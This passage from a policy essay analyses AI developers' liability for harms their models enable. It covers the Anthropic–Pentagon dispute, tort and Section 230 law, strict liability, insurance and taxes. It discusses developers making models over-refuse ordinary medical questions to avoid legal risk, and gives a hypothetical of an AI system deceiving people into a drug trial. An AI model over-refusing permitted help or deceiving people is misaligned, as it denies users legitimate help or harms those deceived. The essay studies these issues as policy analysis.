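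But if the Pentagon can exclude a developer that has neither a bad motive nor special access, it is hard to see which AI developer it could not exclude, since they all sell opaque models and shape how those models behave. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could lead to a designation. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

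Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the decision.

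Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business from the wider ban. In early September, the commerce secretary said that Anthropic had settled its differences with the government, but the Pentagon replied that it still considered the company a supply-chain risk.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

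The $200 million agreement, worth at most $100 million a year over two years, was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. In court, Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and remove 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. The estimate helped Anthropic's case, but the government did not rebut it.

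The actual losses before Lin suspended the measures in March were harder to add up:

- The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies stopped using Claude, most of them within days.
- One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.
- More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.
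- Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

Some customers were worried, but Lin's ruling does not give the number who left. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost its government contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled them, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts and that its valuation had risen. Lin replied that her March order had prevented the damage.

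The rise in valuation at least shows that the dispute didn't deter investors. Some businesses may have preferred a supplier that had stood up to the government, and some people may have subscribed to Claude in sympathy. The court record covers neither group, so it shows the commercial losses from the refusal much better than any gains.

### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI is a rival and had just taken over Anthropic's customer.

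A technical safeguard could in principle protect outsiders better than Anthropic's contract did. If the software blocks requests to help with mass surveillance, nobody has to discover a breach and sue over it. But the safeguard protects nobody if the Pentagon can switch it off, or if it allows every use that government lawyers consider legal. Whether OpenAI's deal is stricter or looser than Anthropic's old one depends on those details.

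Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. If the Pentagon did want to use AI for mass surveillance, it would very likely turn to another supplier, and Anthropic's refusal would only delay it until that supplier's model was ready. The people under surveillance could be worse off if the replacement had weaker limits or made more mistakes.

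Anthropic's stand may still have made a difference by drawing attention. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and staff who sympathise with a competitor's limits can press their own employer for similar ones. They would not have had this opportunity if Anthropic had quietly signed the Pentagon's terms.

### When a customer can punish a refusal

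Hua and Spier's platform gains by blocking a customer if the expected returned cost, θw, exceeds the price, p, and the customer simply leaves. A government can do more than leave. If it can impose a penalty f on a company that refuses it, the refusal is profitable only if

θw > p + f

By Anthropic's own figures, p was about $100 million a year and f could have been $2 billion or more. If Anthropic had thought it had a one-in-ten chance of suffering the full penalty, it would have needed to expect about $300 million a year in returned cost from the two uses for its limits to leave it better off financially. Victims of secret surveillance or of a mistaken strike abroad could hardly have imposed so large a cost on the company.

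So a purely commercial developer would probably have signed. Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused, which suggests that its leaders meant what they said about the limits. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive, if giving in would have led researchers who are hard to replace to leave.

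Other developers can now see how a refusal might hurt them, even if Anthropic eventually wins. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A smaller company could not pay for months of litigation in two courts, so it might drop a safeguard as soon as an official complained, without the government ever punishing it.

Government pressure can also strengthen safeguards. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 pushed Anthropic to tighten that model's safeguards, only months after the government had punished Anthropic for being too restrictive. In both cases the size of the penalty depended on what officials wanted, not necessarily on how much harm outsiders would suffer.

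Congress could settle the dispute over the two uses by writing limits into law. These would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not avoid them by changing suppliers, and elected politicians would have made the decision. Until Congress acts, the limits depend on how much each developer is willing to lose by insisting on them.

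## Making developers pay: tort law, immunity and insurance

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic by withdrawing its business, but someone who loses money to a scammer can usually only sue. *Tort law*, the law of civil wrongs, lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully harmed them, even without a contract between them. Court damages are the most direct way to make a harmful customer cost a developer more than that customer pays.

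American courts have only begun to hear claims about AI models. Most early suits concern harm to users, such as suicides after long conversations with a chatbot. It is much less clear how the same law applies when outsiders are harmed.

### One victim's claim

The stranger in the first example wired $5,000 to a man who had used a chatbot to pose as a young woman. If the victim somehow found out which chatbot he used, she could sue its developer for *negligence*, the failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The victim would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. She would also have to explain why the developer should pay for somebody else's crime.

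A victim's claim against the developer may fail at the first step, which is showing that the developer owed her a duty of care. Everyone has a general duty to take care not to injure other people or damage their property, but courts recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A patient injured because a hacker shut down a hospital's computers would have a better claim than someone who lost her savings to a romance scam.

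Ramakrishnan would fix this with a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did them. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid enabling fraud, because a programmer who taught a teenager to code could then face a jury if the teenager later used the skill to steal. The narrower duty has some precedent in New York, where the highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank over an employee's scheme because the bank knew or should have known he might commit fraud. The proposal probably wouldn't help the victim here, since a man deceived her and the chatbot only assisted him. She would have a better argument if he had told an AI agent to run the whole romance by itself.

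If a court does recognise a duty, it will compare the developer's conduct with that of other companies to decide whether the developer breached it. Failure to follow an industry's safety practices is strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. One developer's safeguard can therefore raise the legal risk for competitors that lack it. But in a lax industry the comparison helps the defendant. A voice-cloning company that only asked users to tick a box could point out that most of the products Consumer Reports tested did no more.

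She may also struggle to find an expert to testify for her. Many people who understand these models used to work for the developers or rely on them for access, and one expert's fee could easily exceed the $5,000 she lost.

Next she has to show that the missing safeguard caused her loss, which is harder than showing that the scammer used the chatbot. The developer can reply that if it had blocked him, he would have switched to another company's model or written the messages himself. Such displacement makes safeguards less useful and also gives a careless developer a legal defence.

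Courts sometimes help plaintiffs who face this problem. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz*, a 1998 case in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. If a court applied this reasoning to the scam, the victim might not have to prove what the scammer would have done without the chatbot.

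### When a criminal's act breaks the chain

The developer's last argument is that the scammer chose to commit the crime, so he alone should pay. Under the modern approach, another person's misuse relieves the defendant of liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI developers would find it hard to say they could not foresee fraud. OpenAI, for example, has published a report about scammers who used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles.

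Foreseeable misuse does not always lead to liability, though. Courts sometimes protect a defendant because they think that liability would be unfair or would do too much damage to ordinary business. They have reached quite different results in different settings:

| Wrongdoer's act | Possible defendant | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Stole anthrax and killed someone with it | Whoever had been storing the anthrax | Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard against theft and misuse |
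| Defrauded an outsider | The investment bank that employed the fraudster | New York's highest court let the claim proceed |
| Drove a newly bought car without a valid licence | The car dealer | Courts found no duty to check customers' licences |
| Committed a mass shooting | The gun's maker | States have differed widely |

Courts seem most willing to impose a duty when the item involved is extremely dangerous or the defendant had been warned about a particular person. A chatbot that writes friendly messages is more like a car than like anthrax, but a model that could help design a pathogen may be closer to anthrax. Negligence law would then give developers more reason to prevent weapons misuse than to prevent fraud, although they already restrict weapons questions more strictly than fraud-related ones. The fraud victim's best hope would be evidence about the scammer, such as proof that the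 developer left his account open for months after WhatsApp reported it.

### How Section 230 ends a case early

The developer may also be able to avoid all these questions by invoking Section 230, a 1996 provision that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If somebody defames you on Facebook, you can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta, as Reason explains.

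A September 2026 ruling shows how much Section 230 can protect a company. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action accused Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe while allowing many apps used for "pig butchering," a scam in which criminals slowly win a victim's trust and then steal money through a fake investment. A federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

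The immunity applied even though the plaintiffs had sued over Google's own advertising, presumably because the dangerous apps came from other people. The states suing over xAI's promises about Grok could face the same obstacle. The ruling also shows how immunity removes the incentive to check apps. If it stands, Google will owe nothing under these claims, however many people lose money through such apps.

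Companies are more exposed to liability when they handle payments. In September 2025, another federal judge in California let consumer protection claims proceed against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games made by other companies, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025). Meta (2026) says in its appeal that the judge held that Section 230 covers hosting and promoting the games but not facilitating purchases inside them. If the appeals court agrees, an app store could be liable for processing a harmful app's payments even if it were immune for listing the app.

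Another suit accused Google of failing to protect customers from gift card scammers. In March 2026, a judge dismissed several claims because most of the alleged conduct was not "attributable to Google", but kept the claims for *conversion* (wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property) (Mealey's *Judge Dismisses All Claims Except Conversion In Google Gift Card Scam Suit* (2026)).

### Whose content is a chatbot's answer?

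Section 230 protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. When a chatbot writes a scammer's messages, the developer's protection therefore depends on whether the words count as the scammer's or the developer's.

Two suits over scam ads on Facebook, both decided in March 2026, give an early indication of how courts may apply Section 230 immunity to generative AI. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that in *Bouck v. Meta* the court refused immunity because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads, the court granted immunity. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because of federal securities law.

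Opponents of immunity for developers say that a chatbot produces something new. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh's observation that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, yet the law holds them responsible for what they say. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral arguments that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

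Some lawyers disagree. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that *Bouck* was wrong because a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* compares generative AI to a recommendation algorithm that passively delivered what users had written, from a 2023 Supreme Court case.

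This argument is stronger for some requests than others. If a scammer writes a lie in Chinese and asks for an English translation, the lie is clearly his. But if he types one sentence and the chatbot invents a woman, her career in finance and six weeks of affectionate messages, it is hard to say that the chatbot merely passed on his words. The developer might then be liable for writing the messages, even though WhatsApp was immune for delivering them.

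Courts are becoming more reluctant to grant immunity early in cases about generative AI, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Congress could settle the question. Senator Josh Hawley backed a bill to make clear that AI companies are not immune for what their systems generate, but it failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected, Fortune (2025) reported.

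### Is broad immunity worth keeping?

In *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025), the economist Kathryn Spier, co-author of the platform model, and the law professor Rory Van Loo argue that economics does not justify such broad protection. Judges and lawmakers assumed that platforms had enough commercial reason to police harmful users, and that liability would stifle innovation. Spier and Van Loo reply that much of the harm falls on people outside the platform, that many wrongdoers are judgment-proof, and that platforms can make money from harmful activity. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more feasible. They agree that liability could discourage useful services, but think lawmakers should respond by adjusting damages or holding platforms liable only when they are at fault.

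The best argument for immunity is that it lets a company end a weak case cheaply. A small developer that spent $100,000 defending each of 200 unfounded suits a year would spend $20 million a year even if it won every case. It might block many honest customers to avoid such suits. This is a good reason to let judges dismiss weak claims quickly, but not to dismiss a claim against a developer that ignored repeated warnings about a scammer.

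### Could contracts replace lawsuits?

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that unrestricted liability could halt the progress of American software. He compares tort suits to a casino where only a lucky few win large sums, and notes that the government has shielded other new technologies, such as COVID vaccines and rocket launches. But he does not expect AI developers to keep the near-immunity that software companies have enjoyed, and doubts that they should.

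Under one of Ball's proposals, contracts would set who pays for which harms. An AI system acting for the developer would quickly negotiate the terms with another acting for its business customer. A florist would get generous terms and a hospital stricter ones. Lawmakers could set minimum standards, and developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims.

A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional pointed out the main weakness of this plan, which is that a contract can divide losses fairly between a developer and its customer, but the injured bystander never signed it. Ball suggests the terms could include compensation for outsiders, but what a bystander would accept depends on what she could win in court without a contract. A scammer would also not negotiate generous terms for his victims. The proposal might work for accidents involving honest businesses, but misuse would still need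 another remedy.

Ball also offers a compromise that would shield developers from liability if they met recognised best practices. This would work better for misuse, since outsiders would benefit from the required safeguards whether or not they could sue. The details would matter, because a tick-box consent check could become a "best practice" if the industry wrote the rules.

### Should careful developers pay too?

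In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil argues that developers should bear the cost of the risks they create for other people. Courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology they barely understand. Developers would also have a reason to invent better safeguards, whereas negligence law mostly rewards them for adopting established ones.

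Courts apply strict liability to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. But they rarely extend it to new activities, and they usually don't apply it to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its control.

Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability would make developers pay for too much. Suppose a model makes sending emails much quicker, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software. Few people would say the developer should pay just because it made email easier. Or suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, the developer would probably make the model refuse far more often than is good for everyone else. This is the same problem as excessive checking in Hua and Spier's model, because the developer pays for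 the harm but does not receive most of the benefit.

Weil would deal with this by subsidising useful kinds of AI development. But a grant would not change the developer's reason to refuse the question about medicine, since each answer would still add to its legal risk. To change that, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, which any government would find hard to administer.

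A narrower rule might apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan objects that these are hard to define. A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous, but it is less clear whether one that can find flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, should count. Defenders need the same abilities to repair their systems, as the demand for Anthropic's Mythos showed.

Ramakrishnan's position is more convincing for fraud, because scammers mostly use abilities that millions of honest people also need. Strict liability makes more sense for a few abilities that have hardly any innocent use.

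### Damages larger than the company

A developer cannot pay more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better here, because a developer can avoid liability by taking reasonable care. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could contribute to a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three levels of safeguards. The table adds the cost of each level to the average loss from a catastrophe. The last column assumes a court would accept the middle level as reasonable care.

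| Safeguards | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to developer under strict liability | Cost to developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

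Society would be best off with the comprehensive safeguards, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic ones. A negligence rule makes the advanced safeguards the developer's cheapest choice, and the switch almost halves the cost to society. But if the court required comprehensive safeguards, advanced ones would no longer protect the developer from liability, and it would go back to the basic ones. A negligence rule therefore helps only if the required care costs the developer less than it expects to lose by being careless.

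Weil would instead punish developers for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The developer owes $10 million in compensation. If a jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Weil would add *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, of $20 million for each participant, or $2 billion in all.

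Even $2 billion may be too little if near misses are rare. If only one risky system in ten causes a smaller accident that reveals the risk, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society an average of $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for this, and many developers could not pay that either. Weil acknowledges that the proposal works badly if such accidents are unlikely.

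The law would also have to change. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger. Juries would struggle to estimate a 0.2% chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

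### A reason not to look

Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out what its customers do. An investigation may help it show that it took care, but the records may also help victims prove causation. If the records show that managers knew about a risk and ignored it, a jury may add punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive to investigate especially worrying for AI, because governments and the public rely heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

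Lawsuits can also reveal information. Lawyers who have to prove negligence search a company's records for evidence, and these searches have helped start recalls of dangerous cars. In one of the suits against OpenAI over a suicide, the family alleges that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The public might have heard less about this dispute if the family had not needed to prove negligence.

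A lawsuit can uncover what a company already knows, but the fear of lawsuits may stop it from learning more beforehand. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it had not tried to find and disclose that kind of harm, or had not hired independent investigators. A developer that kept no records would then take a larger risk than one that investigated. Ramakrishnan still doubts that this would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts with legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but dangerous abilities have emerged since then.

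### Harm that lawsuits miss

Most fraud victims would never reach these arguments, because they don't know which model the criminal used. If victims can identify the model in only one case in 100, a developer that fully compensates those victims still pays for only 1% of the harm.

Harm spread across the public, such as the effect of a false news story, is even harder to bring to court. Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about how central tort law should be, but both accept that it cannot deal well with disinformation and election interference.

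Developers of open-weight models have no logs that could link them to an attack, so fear of lawsuits could encourage a company to release its model openly, even though that gives it the least control. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, the company also has to consider that a jury might find an open release careless. That offers some protection, but the victim must first show which model the hacker used.

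Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open-weight models. Investigators would search much harder for the model behind such an attack than for the one behind a $5,000 scam. But Weil accepts that if the release only helped competitors catch up, and one of them became careless in its hurry to stay ahead, a victim of that company could not sue Meta. Weil suggests that governments may need to regulate open-weight releases directly.

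### When insurance reduces harm

Companies often insure themselves against lawsuits, so liability may affect developers mainly through the price of insurance. An insurer can reduce harm if it can see how careful a developer is and charges careful developers less. Suppose a voice-cloning company pays $1 million a year for insurance, and checking that people consent to having their voices cloned would cost it $200,000. If the insurer cuts the premium by $400,000 for companies that check, adding the check saves the company money. If every company pays the same premium, insurance makes the company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm either way.

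To set such prices, an insurer needs enough past claims to know which safeguards work. Car insurers have millions of accidents to study, but courts have made few awards for the misuse of AI. General-purpose models are particularly hard to insure because people can misuse them in so many ways. Ball notes that no good numerical models of catastrophic AI risk exist.

The insurer also cares only about harm it may have to pay for. If Section 230 protects the developer, or victims can't tell which model a scammer used, the insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to ask for better safeguards. It also has no financial reason to try to prevent losses above the policy's limit. If the policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer would pay the same amount for a $1 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one.

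An insurer that can't price a risk may exclude it from the policy. The developer then has to pay any damages itself, which gives it more reason to be careful, but victims can recover only what the developer owns. A large developer may not mind an exclusion, since it can afford to pay for ordinary harms, but a small business that uses its model may be unable to take the risk.

Weil would make insurance compulsory and require more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release its model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. Each release would therefore need approval from an insurer or investors with money at stake and less enthusiasm for the product. The rule would also apply before anyone was hurt, though the insurer would still underestimate harm that victims could not trace to its source.

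Governments have sometimes limited what an industry must pay for the harm it causes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants must insure themselves up to a certain amount, and the public bears most of the risk beyond it. Ball mentions this as a possible long-term model for catastrophic AI risks. Weil opposes it because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make every advanced AI system safe. Weil therefore thinks developers should keep as much of the risk as possible. A cap would help to compensate some victims, but it would give developers no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit.

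### Why not tax the harm?

A tax would avoid the need to trace each victim's loss to a model. Economists often recommend one for pollution. Nobody can show which factory's carbon dioxide caused a particular flood, but a government can measure each factory's emissions and tax every ton. Weil argues that with AI, a particular harm can sometimes be traced to a model, but no unit comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide measures how much risk a developer has created.

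Governments could tax something easy to count, such as subscriptions. In the earlier invented example, a thousand abusers among a million subscribers did $5 million of harm a year. A tax of $5 per subscriber would raise that amount, which the government could use to compensate victims. But a developer that blocked an abuser would save only $5 in tax and lose his $240 subscription, so the tax would give it almost no added reason to look for abusers. Honest subscribers would pay for the fraud, and a careful developer would owe as much per customer as a careless one.

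A better tax would depend on how much harm each company's customers did. That would require knowing which model was used in each fraud, which the FBI's crime figures don't include. The government could instead estimate the harm by testing each company's safeguards, and charge more if its testers could easily clone a stranger's voice or write a scam. Developers would then have a reason to improve their safeguards even if no victim could sue them, but also a reason to prepare for the test rather than for real criminals.
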